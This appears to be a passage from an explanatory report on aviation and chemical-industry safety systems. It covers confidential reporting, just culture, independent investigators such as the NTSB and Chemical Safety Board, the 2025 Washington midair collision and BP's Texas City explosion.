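4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip provides the proof. Controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

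The FAA narrowed the original waiver of penalties in July 1979 after a dispute with the industry. Reynard thought that keeping the broad version would eventually have ended the programme. He also judged that a reporting system could succeed without any waiver of penalties, but not without a ban on using the reports. Later experience fits his view. Reporting continued to grow under the narrower terms, and AOPA notes that about 42% of reports involve no broken rule, so the people who filed them did not need a waiver.

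Confidential reporting does not seem to have hindered enforcement much, at least at first. In the first three months, the FAA asked NASA 169 times whether anyone had reported a particular incident, and NASA had a matching report in only 16 cases.

### Just culture in three hard cases

These terms are one version of what safety specialists call a *just culture*, a rule for discipline that spares honest error and punishes recklessness and deliberate violation. Few people object to the principle, but it is hard to decide which kind of conduct a real case involves. A laboratory that adopted the rule would have the same difficulty.

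A pilot who misreads an altitude twice in three years and promptly reports both mistakes can have the waiver the second time if the FAA never learned of the first mistake, but not if it found a violation, even one it didn't penalize. This rule is easy to administer, and it stops people from using reports to avoid penalties indefinitely. But it makes the waiver depend on what the FAA happened to discover, even though the second mistake may be as honest as the first. It would be more useful to find out whether other pilots misread the same altitude, because the chart probably needs changing if many do, and the pilot probably needs retraining if only this one does.

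A mechanic who knowingly skips an inspection step because the aircraft is late does not qualify for the waiver, because the violation was deliberate. The FAA still may not use the mechanic's own report to NASA as evidence, unless the act was a crime or led to an accident, but it can impose a penalty if it learns of the violation from someone else. Without this exclusion, anyone could deliberately break a rule and avoid the penalty by filing a report.

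The drawback is that managers may never hear about shortcuts that have become routine. If the schedule leaves no time for an inspection, every mechanic on the shift may be skipping it, and each has a reason to keep quiet. In 1976, Billings and colleagues received many reports of inadvertent violations but very few that suggested deliberate ones. Deliberate violations may have been rare, or people may have chosen not to report them.

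The hardest case is the supervisor who knew about the shortcut and let it continue. The FAA's waiver protects the person who committed a violation, but its conditions do not address people who tolerated one. A similar situation arose in the control tower at Washington National before the 2025 collision, where the operations manager testified that controllers coped with tightly spaced arrivals by "making it work". Supervisors could assign helicopters and airliners to one controller, which increased that controller's workload. The NTSB found that supervisors had little guidance on when this was safe and, since 2023, had not been required to record their reasons.

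Punishing a supervisor in that position would be unfair if managers higher up had set the volume of traffic and ignored complaints about it. Applying just culture consistently would mean judging everyone involved, from the controller to the head of the organisation, by whether they knew about the danger and whether they could have reduced it. After the collision, the FAA reassigned the tower's managers. The NTSB thought this appeared inconsistent with the non-punitive culture that a senior FAA official had described.

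### Airline programmes and flight recorders

Airlines run their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. By 2016, according to Connell, 110 carriers and other operators had 254 of these programs, often separate ones for pilots, mechanics and cabin crew. A committee with members from the company, the union and the FAA reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, nobody can use it as grounds for discipline. The committee rejects reports of deliberate violations, gross negligence, drug or alcohol use and crimes.

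An airline can tailor a solution to its own aircraft and routes. But NASA warns that a company may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information, and that other airlines learn nothing unless the company shares what it knows. United's internal programme had this weakness in 1974. Most airline programmes now support sharing their reports with NASA.

Unlike all of these schemes, flight-data monitoring does not depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to report it. The airline routinely collects data from the aircraft's recorders and searches them for signs of trouble, such as a collision alert. This catches events that the crew missed or preferred not to mention, and it measures them more accurately than the crew could. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded figure.

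Flight recorders show what an aircraft did but rarely why the crew flew it that way. One on the United flight could have recorded the early descent, but only the pilots could explain that they had misunderstood the clearance.

Automatic monitoring also misses some events. The collision-avoidance system on airliners first gives a *traffic advisory*, which tells the crew to look out for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a *resolution advisory*, which tells them to climb or descend. The system gives no resolution advisories below about 900 feet. It still gives traffic advisories at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using Washington National were not set up to record them. Monitoring therefore missed many encounters just before landing.

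### What voluntary counts cannot measure

As in the airline and mining data, a count of reports reflects candour as well as danger:

reports = events × share of events reported.

The number of reports alone doesn't show whether an airport has become safer, because it depends on both how many close calls happen and what share of them pilots report. Suppose an airport has 500 close calls in a year and pilots report 20% of them, which makes 100 reports. The next year there are 150 reports. Close calls may have risen to 750 with pilots still reporting 20%, which would mean the airport had become more dangerous. Close calls may have stayed at 500 while pilots became more willing to report and reported 30%. Or the airport may have become safer, with close calls falling to 375 and pilots reporting 40%.

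The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to determine trends or to compare how common different events are. It recommends using them to find hazards, which may take only one good report.

The number of reports ASRS receives can grow much faster than the danger of flying. It received about 32,000 reports a year by the late 1990s, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and 94,302 in 2017. Yet The Air Current, an aviation news service, called the 2025 Washington collision the first major US commercial air disaster in 16 years. Part of the growth in reports came from airlines sending in their employees' reports electronically.

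### The collision near Washington in January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided half a mile from Washington National, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published helicopter route along the Potomac River, but was flying above the route's 200-foot limit.

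A helicopter flying at the route's altitude limit over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33, and even closer if it flew farther over the river.

Many reporting and monitoring systems covered this airport, so the collision is a good test of whether warnings lead to action. Afterwards, the NTSB collected each system's records of helicopters and aeroplanes coming close together there.

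| Source | Close approaches recorded near the airport | Period | Who had access before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airlines | 85 | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | Each airline; the FAA's data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 | FAA; the data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | FAA; the data-sharing programme |
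| Reports to NASA | 33 | 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | 0 | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | Army |
| Resolution advisories in airlines' flight data | 78 | 2021 to 2024 | Each airline; the data-sharing programme |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | FAA; the data-sharing programme |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically (included in the row above) | 85 | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | FAA; the data-sharing programme |

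The rows cannot be added because some events appear in more than one, and each system defines a close approach differently. Many of the 15,214 encounters broke no rule, since helicopter crews could legally keep clear of an airliner by watching it. This was normal practice at Washington National, and the NTSB considered it part of the problem.

The Army's zero reflects a lack of reporting rather than an absence of close calls. Military helicopters made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the collision, yet no pilot in the brigade had filed a hazard report of any kind in the preceding year. The Army also did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Radar data later showed that about half the helicopters on that stretch of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at least once, which such monitoring could have revealed earlier.

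Most of the organisations involved saw only part of the evidence. PSA Airlines had its own pilots' reports and flight data but not the radar records. Helicopter operators usually did not know they had set off an alert in an airliner, because it sounded only in the airliner's cockpit. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

The FAA had access to most of the data, ran the control tower and approved the helicopter routes, but it still missed the danger, partly because it relied on measures that hid it. Aircraft near Washington National received 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so the airport looked safer than average. But that figure covered all traffic and omitted encounters at low heights, where the collision-avoidance system doesn't issue these advisories. FAA software also flagged 874 potentially risky encounters in the area between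 June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of them as a near mid-air collision.

The right warnings are easy to pick out after an accident. The 90 relevant mandatory reports were among 172,518 connected with the airport's airspace, or about one in 1,900. An analyst reviewing all of them in 2024 would probably have found other worrying patterns that never led to a crash.

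People at the airport had already identified this danger. On 24 May 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same place. Tower controllers then formed a working group on helicopter traffic and proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years. Members of the group recalled that senior FAA managers never explained why they did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas, or "hotspots", on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charts used that term only for places on the ground. Its own rules required it to review helicopter routes every year, but it could not give the NTSB any record of reviews for these routes.

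Fear of punishment played some part. A former safety specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Other staff spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. But controllers said they felt comfortable using their confidential programme, and they had filed 520 reports through it in less than 13 years. This protected channel seems to have worked better than reporting through managers.

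The FAA had already received the most important message and had not acted on it, though better protection for reporters might have produced more reports. The summary of the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on recommendations to reduce collision risk as part of the probable cause. The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts just over six weeks after the crash.

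The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one. These measures would let airlines, the Army and the public see a pattern that previously only the FAA could have assembled, but they would not require the FAA to respond if controllers again asked it to move a route.

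## Independent accident investigation

The FAA was badly placed to investigate the 2025 collision near Washington because its own inaction was among the causes. The NTSB was free to report this because it is independent of both the FAA and its parent department, the Department of Transportation.

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation. It cut those ties in a 1974 law, reasoning that an investigator must be able to criticise the department's agencies.

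### Why investigators neither regulate nor prosecute

Regulators write the rules, approve equipment and inspect operators, so a serious accident always raises the question of whether they did this well. If a regulator's own staff investigated, they might have to blame their colleagues. They would also tend to look for broken rules, since enforcing rules is their job. If everyone followed the rules and the accident still happened, the rules may need changing, and others are more likely to notice this than the people who wrote them.

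Prosecutors have to prove only that a particular person committed an offence. An accident investigator also needs to know why a competent person made the mistake and whether others would make it too. The people who can best explain that often have the most to lose. A controller who expects criminal charges will probably take a lawyer's advice and say little.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an accident investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Countries must keep the investigation separate from any proceedings that assign blame. They must also refuse to release witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of release outweighs the harm to future investigations.

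The rule gives nobody immunity. Police, regulators and bereaved families can pursue their own cases with evidence they gather themselves. In the United States, the FBI takes over the lead if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds that an intentional crime may have caused the crash.

### How the NTSB works

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other transport, including railways and pipelines, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Operators must preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody, and nobody may handle the wreckage without its permission. Except in criminal cases, its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies.

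No agency can employ experts on every engine and flight computer, so the NTSB invites airlines, manufacturers and unions to become "parties" to the investigation and supply specialists, who work under NTSB staff. The parties may not send lawyers or insurers. Their specialists help establish the facts, and each party can submit proposed conclusions, but no party takes part in the final analysis. The FAA, which is part of the Department of Transportation, is always a party, but the law bars the department from helping to decide the probable cause.

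Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put their factual reports and much of the supporting evidence in a public file, so anyone can check the board's conclusions against them. The board has up to five members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. They vote on the staff's conclusions and recommendations, and for major accidents they do so in a public meeting.

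Federal law also keeps the NTSB's report out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to help with investigations. The protection is limited, because courts admit the investigators' factual reports and a plaintiff's lawyer can read everything in the public file. So a manufacturer that lends its engineers to the NTSB still has reason to worry about what those engineers write down.

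### Recommendations without legal force

The NTSB sends recommendations to whoever could fix the problem, but it cannot order changes. It follows each recommendation until it considers the matter closed, usually several years later. The Secretary of Transportation must by law answer its recommendations within 90 days but may reject them.

A seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, shows how independent investigation can work. In September 2022 the pilot lost control in flight, and all ten people aboard died. Investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the tail, which had let the mechanism unscrew. The manufacturer then rewrote its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they take the mechanism apart, instead of deciding whether to reuse the old one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) closed its three recommendations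 from the case in April 2026.

The NTSB's overall record looks good. Its *Safety Recommendations* page lists more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967. In 2025 the agency closed 67 with responses it found acceptable and 9 with responses it found unacceptable, so 88% of those closures were favourable. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* gave an older figure of almost 82%, when the total stood at about 12,100.

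These percentages cover all kinds of recipients, so they can hide one that seldom acts. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations. In aviation, the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that cost and competing priorities had delayed improvements for years. The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision. Six months later, its chair publicly complained about those still open (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

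Making recommendations binding would turn the investigator into a regulator. It would then have its own rules to defend when the next accident happened, and companies would contest its findings as they contest fines. A regulator may also have good reason to refuse a recommendation, because it has to consider the cost and what else the money could do, while the NTSB can recommend whatever would make an accident less likely. The weakness of non-binding recommendations is that a regulator can let one lapse by delay, without having to defend a refusal.

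### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress copied the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) model for the chemical industry in 1990. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which opened in 1998, investigates accidental chemical releases that kill or seriously injure people or cause substantial damage. Like the NTSB, it is supposed to have five members, publishes its findings and cannot fine anyone. It can enter sites and demand documents, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in damages suits.

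The Chemical Safety Board has about a tenth as many staff as the National Transportation Safety Board. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 42 staff, two board members and a budget of $14.4 million.

The Board's size limits what it can investigate. Since March 2020, a federal rule has required companies to report serious releases to it. The 1990 law had called for such a rule, but the Board adopted one only after the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) sued, as PEER's *Understaffed Chemical Safety Board ripe for revamp as probes lag* recounts. By September 2025 companies had reported more than 555 incidents, including 120 in the final year of that period, when the Board sent investigators to six new ones. In 2025 it began publishing short summaries of incidents it lacked the resources to visit. The three volumes cover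 81 incidents, and other plants can learn from them what happened but seldom what caused it.

The Board has also had trouble finishing investigations. By 2022 it had a large backlog, with some investigations open since 2016. That year the inspector general who oversees it found that leadership problems, too few staff and unclear procedures had interfered with its mission, according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*. New leaders cleared the backlog by December 2023. The four reports the Board issued in fiscal 2025 each took 12 to 15 months.

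By the same date the Board had closed 902 of its 1,025 recommendations (88%) and left 123 open, but a recommendation can be closed without being adopted. Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump administration tries to slash funding for chemical disaster oversight* reports a slightly earlier count, when recipients had adopted 843 of 1,019 recommendations and 128 were open. The Board had apparently closed the other 48 without adoption. The adoption rate was about 83%, close to the NTSB's older figure.

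### The attempts to close it

President Trump's White House asked Congress to abolish the Chemical Safety Board in five budget requests between 2017 and 2025. Congress refused each time, as Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports. A sixth request followed in April 2026. The Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* contains little more than a paragraph on what the agency does and a request for $0.

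According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Admin Wants to Close Watchdog on West Virginia's Chemical Disasters* (2026), the administration mainly argues that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) already do this work. The work does overlap somewhat, since all three agencies may send people to the same site. But the EPA and OSHA write and enforce the rules, so neither can credibly judge whether its own rules contributed to an accident. Congress created the Board because it thought existing agencies were not investigating major chemical accidents well enough.

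The industry also wants to keep the Board. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, told reporters that it was lobbying for the Board and called the Board's reports a valuable resource (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*). Companies would have little reason to defend an investigator whose reports they found useless, although they might also prefer one that cannot fine them.

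Two fatal accidents in the spring of 2026 changed the politics. In April a leak at the Ames Goldsmith plant in Kanawha County, West Virginia, killed two workers and injured dozens of people. On 26 May a tank burst at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The tank released about 900,000 gallons (3.4 million litres) of white liquor, a caustic liquid that breaks down wood, just after workers began arriving for the day.

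ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reports the Board's first findings on Longview, published in August. Ten months before the accident, an inspection contractor found the tank wall thinner than the calculated safe minimum and classed the tank as "not fit for continued service" unless the company, Nippon Dynawave, corrected this. The contractor inspected the outside twice more, in October and February, and found large areas still too thin. Nippon Dynawave had not repaired the tank, inspected its inside, reduced its load or taken it out of service.

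The Board has not yet established why the tank failed when it did. An equipment shutdown that night had stopped the flow out of the tank while liquid kept coming in, so it was nearly full by 6:20 a.m. The early findings were still useful because owners of similar tanks could check their own inspection records without waiting for a final report.

A week after the accident, the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment that added more than $5 million to the Board's proposed funding for 2027, bringing it to $14 million (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident*, 2026). The full-year bill had not become law as the fiscal year approached, so Congress passed a stopgap that keeps most agencies at their 2026 funding. The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's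 TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

In early December the Board therefore had a few days of assured funding left, though it was still producing reports. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) describes one, published in September, on a furnace explosion at a Shell plastics plant in Pennsylvania. Workers had inadvertently opened valves that let flammable gas flow backwards, and the explosion did $95 million of damage.

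The Board's shortage of members may prove more serious than its shortage of money. With two members, both must agree before the Board can act. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, points out that a single member could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a recommendation. Members serve fixed five-year terms, and the two who remain were already in office when the previous chair left in July 2022, so both terms end by July 2027. Nippon Dynawave does not expect anyone to determine the root cause at Longview before late spring or summer 2027. Unless the President nominates new members and the Senate confirms them, the investigators may finish their work with nobody in office to approve it.

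### Company experts, evidence and skill

Companies that take part in an investigation usually have a financial stake in the result. In the late 1990s the NTSB commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which warned that the parties supplying experts were often the likely defendants in lawsuits over the same crash. An engineer may bias the findings without lying, by suggesting tests that point away from the company's product or by not mentioning an old internal study.

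The usual reply is that the parties check one another. When a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing argued that the pilots' use of the rudder could explain the crash, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder system. After more than four years, the NTSB concluded that a jammed valve had probably moved the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. This check depends on the parties having opposed interests and comparable expertise, since nobody else can challenge a manufacturer's account of equipment that only the manufacturer understands.

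The NTSB can also punish a party to an investigation. In 2024, it was investigating why a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. It cut off Boeing's access to information about the investigation after a Boeing executive discussed unpublished details with reporters.

That case also showed how easily evidence disappears. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the blowout before anyone switched it off. Boeing could find no record of its staff removing and refitting the panel, and the factory's security video from that time no longer existed. The NTSB had full legal control over the evidence but could not recover what had not been kept. An industry that wants useful investigations has to decide in advance what to record and how long to keep it.

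The Chemical Safety Board has weaker control. After an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013, the federal bureau that investigates arson and explosives controlled the site. The Board's chairman complained that its investigators had waited weeks for proper access while the bureau irreversibly altered the scene. At Longview, the company's contractors are taking the tank apart and storing the pieces under procedures that government investigators helped to develop and reviewed, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026). This arrangement is sensible for an agency with 42 staff and an enormous damaged tank to examine, but it works only if investigators can check each step.

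Independent investigators also need technical expertise. The law requires the Board's members to have technical qualifications, but a federal hiring freeze in 2025 kept the agency from filling posts for technical specialists. An agency without enough experts of its own has to rely on the company's, and may not be able to tell when they are wrong.

### Five conditions of independence

Five questions help to judge whether any investigation is independent, whatever its organisers call it. The two American boards do not score equally well.

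| Question | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | Congress requires an investigation of every civil aviation accident; the NTSB decides which causes to pursue | The Board, but staff shortages force it to pass over most reported releases |
| Who holds the evidence? | The NTSB | Often the company or another agency |
| Who may redact? | The NTSB, under laws on trade secrets and cockpit recordings | The Board, which rules on companies' claims of trade secrecy |
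| Who pays? | Congress | Congress, against the President's repeated requests |
| Who publishes? | The NTSB's members, by vote | The Board's members, if at least two are in office |

An investigation with too narrow a scope can produce an accurate but useless answer. Investigators asked only whether a mechanic followed the manual are likely to miss errors in the manual itself. They need to be free to trace causes up to senior managers and the regulator.

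Whoever holds the evidence can lose it or choose which parts to share. If the evidence is too large or too sensitive to move and the operator has to keep it, investigators need their own copies or the right to watch every test.

Some redactions are legitimate, such as those that remove a formula competitors could steal or a detail that would help an attacker. The operator can ask for them, but someone else should decide, and the published report should show where text is missing. Otherwise, the operator could hide an embarrassing mistake by calling it a trade secret.

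Being paid compromises investigators' independence mainly when the payer can stop the payments or choose not to hire them again. The Chemical Safety Board's history suggests that a fixed levy on a whole industry might leave investigators freer than an annual funding vote by politicians. Investigators should also be able to publish without the operator's consent, because an operator that can hold back a damaging report will often be tempted to do so.

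A company that meets none of these conditions may still hire honest, careful investigators, and its managers may learn a great deal from them. But if the company chose the questions, kept the records and approved the text, outsiders cannot tell a candid report from a selective one.

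## Rules, inspection and public disclosure in the chemical industry

Governments in Europe and the United States require chemical plants to plan against major accidents, admit inspectors and give the public some information about the danger. Most of these rules stem from two disasters in which people living near a plant learned too late what it could release.

### Seveso, Bhopal and the laws that followed

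On 10 July 1976, a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso, a town north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. No people died immediately, but thousands of animals died, and nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed a disfiguring skin disease. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities about the dioxin, and the first families left their homes about two weeks after the release.

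The European Community responded in 1982 with the first Seveso Directive. It required operators to identify their major hazards and report them to the authorities, and it gave people living nearby the right to know what to do in an accident. Stricter versions followed in 1996 and 2012.

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and about 40 tonnes of toxic gas drifted over the city. Estimates of the number of people killed range from under 4,000 to more than 15,000. The equipment meant to cool, neutralise or burn off the gas was out of service or too small for a leak of that size. Few residents knew what the plant stored, and doctors did not know what had poisoned their patients.

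The Bhopal plant belonged to a subsidiary of an American company, Union Carbide. In August 1985, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act the following year. The law requires plants to tell local emergency planners and the fire department which hazardous chemicals they store, and to report dangerous releases immediately.

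The 1986 law was mainly about information. In 1990, a year after an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, Congress ordered two sets of rules to prevent accidents. OSHA issued its process safety standard in 1992 to protect workers, and the EPA issued its Risk Management Program in 1996 to protect the public.

### What a plant must do, and who can see it

The tanker depot in the earlier example would have to comply with both sets of rules if its toxic liquid were on the official lists and it held more than a threshold quantity.

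The depot would begin with a hazard analysis, in which a team identifies how a filling could go wrong and checks what would stop a release. It would have to revisit the analysis every five years. Before fitting a different type of cut-off valve, it would have to review in writing how the change might affect safety. It would also have to start an investigation within 48 hours of any event that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The law therefore already requires plants to investigate their worst near misses, which would probably include the depot's 50 cut-off failures.

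The EPA would require the depot to list its serious accidents of the past five years, plan its emergency response and estimate the worst case. That estimate assumes that the largest tank empties in light winds and that no pump, valve or alarm limits the release. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes three levels of duty. The lightest applies to processes with no recent harm outside the site and nobody living within reach of the worst case. The heaviest is almost identical to OSHA's standard.

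| Information about a US plant | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Hazardous chemicals stored | Emergency planners and firefighters; residents on request |
| Serious accidents in the past five years | The EPA; the public on request |
| Worst-case estimate | The EPA and emergency planners; the public under restrictions |
| Hazard analyses, near-miss investigations and audits | The company, its workers and inspectors |

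The public therefore has the least access to the information that could give the best warning of an accident. No federal system collects near-miss reports from chemical plants the way NASA collects them from pilots, so operators at a depot in Ohio may never learn that the same type of valve failed at one in Texas.

European law requires operators of the sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances to write a safety report showing that they have their major hazards under control. Authorities must visit those sites every year unless they have set a schedule based on risk, and must shut down a plant whose precautions are seriously deficient. Governments send reports of major accidents, and some instructive near misses, to a European database that anyone can search.

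### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a 170-foot (52-metre) distillation tower after maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that they pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

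The tower overflowed into a pipe, and the weight of the liquid forced open the relief valves at the bottom. The liquid then filled a drum whose chimney was open to the air, shot out of the top and evaporated into a flammable cloud. An idling pickup truck probably ignited it. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured another 180 people. The contractors who died were working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet (37 metres) from the drum.

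The refinery's injury rate, the usual measure of safety, was a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 managers showed a visiting executive their "best ever" figure. But releases of hazardous material from pipes and vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Anyone who trusted Heinrich's triangle would have concluded from the injury rate that an explosion was becoming less likely. The rate was a poor guide even to deaths, because BP counted each of the three workers' deaths at the refinery in 2004 the same as any other injury.

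There were also direct warnings about the equipment that failed. Flammable material had escaped from the same chimney in eight serious incidents. Company databases listed five as environmental releases and omitted the other three. According to the Board's detailed analysis, the refinery investigated two of the incidents as safety incidents, though the summary of the same report gives the number as zero. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range. The control computer stored these readings, but operators did not report them and managers did not look at them.

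Replacing the open chimney with a flare, which burns off escaping gas, would have removed the danger. In 1992, OSHA cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation in a settlement with Amoco, the owner at the time. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting this drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs in 1999 and proposed another 25% cut for 2005, though it later restored part of the funding for 2005.

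Employees were afraid both of an accident and of reporting problems. The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months and that it was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

Managers had introduced a policy called "Just Culture" the year before. The written policy was much like aviation's, but it was part of a campaign to make workers follow rules. The refinery's head increased punishment to create a "culture of discipline", and the campaign did nothing about worn-out equipment. When consultants surveyed 1,080 employees a few months later, many said they felt blamed when they were hurt. A laboratory or AI company could adopt the same label and likewise end up with fewer reports.

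Rewards had a similar effect. The refinery closed 95% of its process safety tasks on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The manager in charge of process safety noted that the figure had fallen since 2003, when BP stopped counting it towards bonuses. BP's senior executives considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

### Inspectors who seldom came

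OSHA had the legal power to find these problems. It planned to enforce its 1992 standard mainly through comprehensive inspections that could each take weeks or months. From 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors completed nine planned inspections of this kind in industries with about 2,800 plants, and none at an oil refinery. State agencies completed another 48. Federal inspectors made 77 other visits under the programme, but these followed accidents, complaints or referrals and usually covered less.

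Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, OSHA had made one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998. In the 20 years before the explosion, it recorded at least ten deaths at the refinery and collected $77,860 in fines. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million. The EPA had never carried out a planned audit of the refinery under its own programme.

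A shortage of trained inspectors was part of the reason. OSHA also chose where to inspect largely by injury rates, so the same low injury rate that reassured BP's executives made OSHA less likely to inspect.

Other authorities did much more. Contra Costa County in California had five engineers for 48 hazardous plants and inspected each plant every three years. British regulators carried out a planned inspection lasting 80 to 150 days at each of the country's nine refineries every year.

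Intensive inspection did not prevent a series of accidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. Even so, a team spending months at Texas City would very probably have noticed the tower's readings and the trailers beside the drum. British investigators had concluded after Grangemouth that BP needed separate measures of process safety because injury rates were an unreliable guide to it, but BP did not apply that lesson in Texas.

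### The Baker panel

In August 2005, before finishing its own investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine how it managed safety. The Board wanted experts from aviation, space exploration, nuclear energy and the submarine service as well as from the process industries. BP agreed, and James Baker, a former U.S. Secretary of State, chaired the 11-member panel.

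The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions, which created "a false sense of confidence". Audits mainly checked whether the required systems existed and paid less attention to whether they worked. BP also combined the refineries' figures before reporting them to senior executives, which could hide poor results at one site.

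The panel thought staff probably reported too few near misses. Trust in managers varied between sites, although all had the same owner and were subject to the same federal rules. The Cherry Point refinery in Washington State had an open atmosphere, while Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not. The law can require a plant to investigate near misses, but whether staff report them to managers depends largely on the managers themselves.

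The panel met some of the standards of independence for accident investigators. It published its report and had sole responsibility for the text, although BP could comment on factual accuracy. But BP paid for the work, and the panel's charter barred it from assigning blame or looking for the explosion's root causes. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* acknowledged BP's funding and still called the work independent and credible.

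The panel's limited scope affected its findings on cost-cutting. The Board blamed cost-cutting for weakening safety at the refinery, but the panel wrote that it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety to save money. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel had "found no evidence" of this, which was more favorable to BP than the panel's own wording.

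The panel recommended that BP's directors hire an independent monitor for at least five years and report publicly on progress. Outsiders could then check whether BP kept its promises, which a single report would not allow.

### Measuring process safety

The Board and the panel both called for industry-wide process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, published a four-tier set in 2010. Texas City provides examples of what might have been recorded in each tier.

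| Tier | What it counts | Texas City example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious results, such as a death, an evacuation or the loss of a large quantity | The explosion |
| 2 | Releases with lesser results | Probably some of the 607 leaks in 2004 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety barriers, such as readings outside safe limits | Liquid above the gauge's range in most start-ups |
| 4 | Whether people complete safety work | 79% of process safety tasks closed on time, against a target of 90% |

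This pyramid is better than Heinrich's because every level concerns the same hazard, the escape of dangerous material. Fixed thresholds also make it harder to dismiss a large release as minor. But the lower tiers are easier to manipulate. A manager can raise the share of tasks closed on time by setting later deadlines or by ticking off work nobody has done, a habit investigators found at Texas City.

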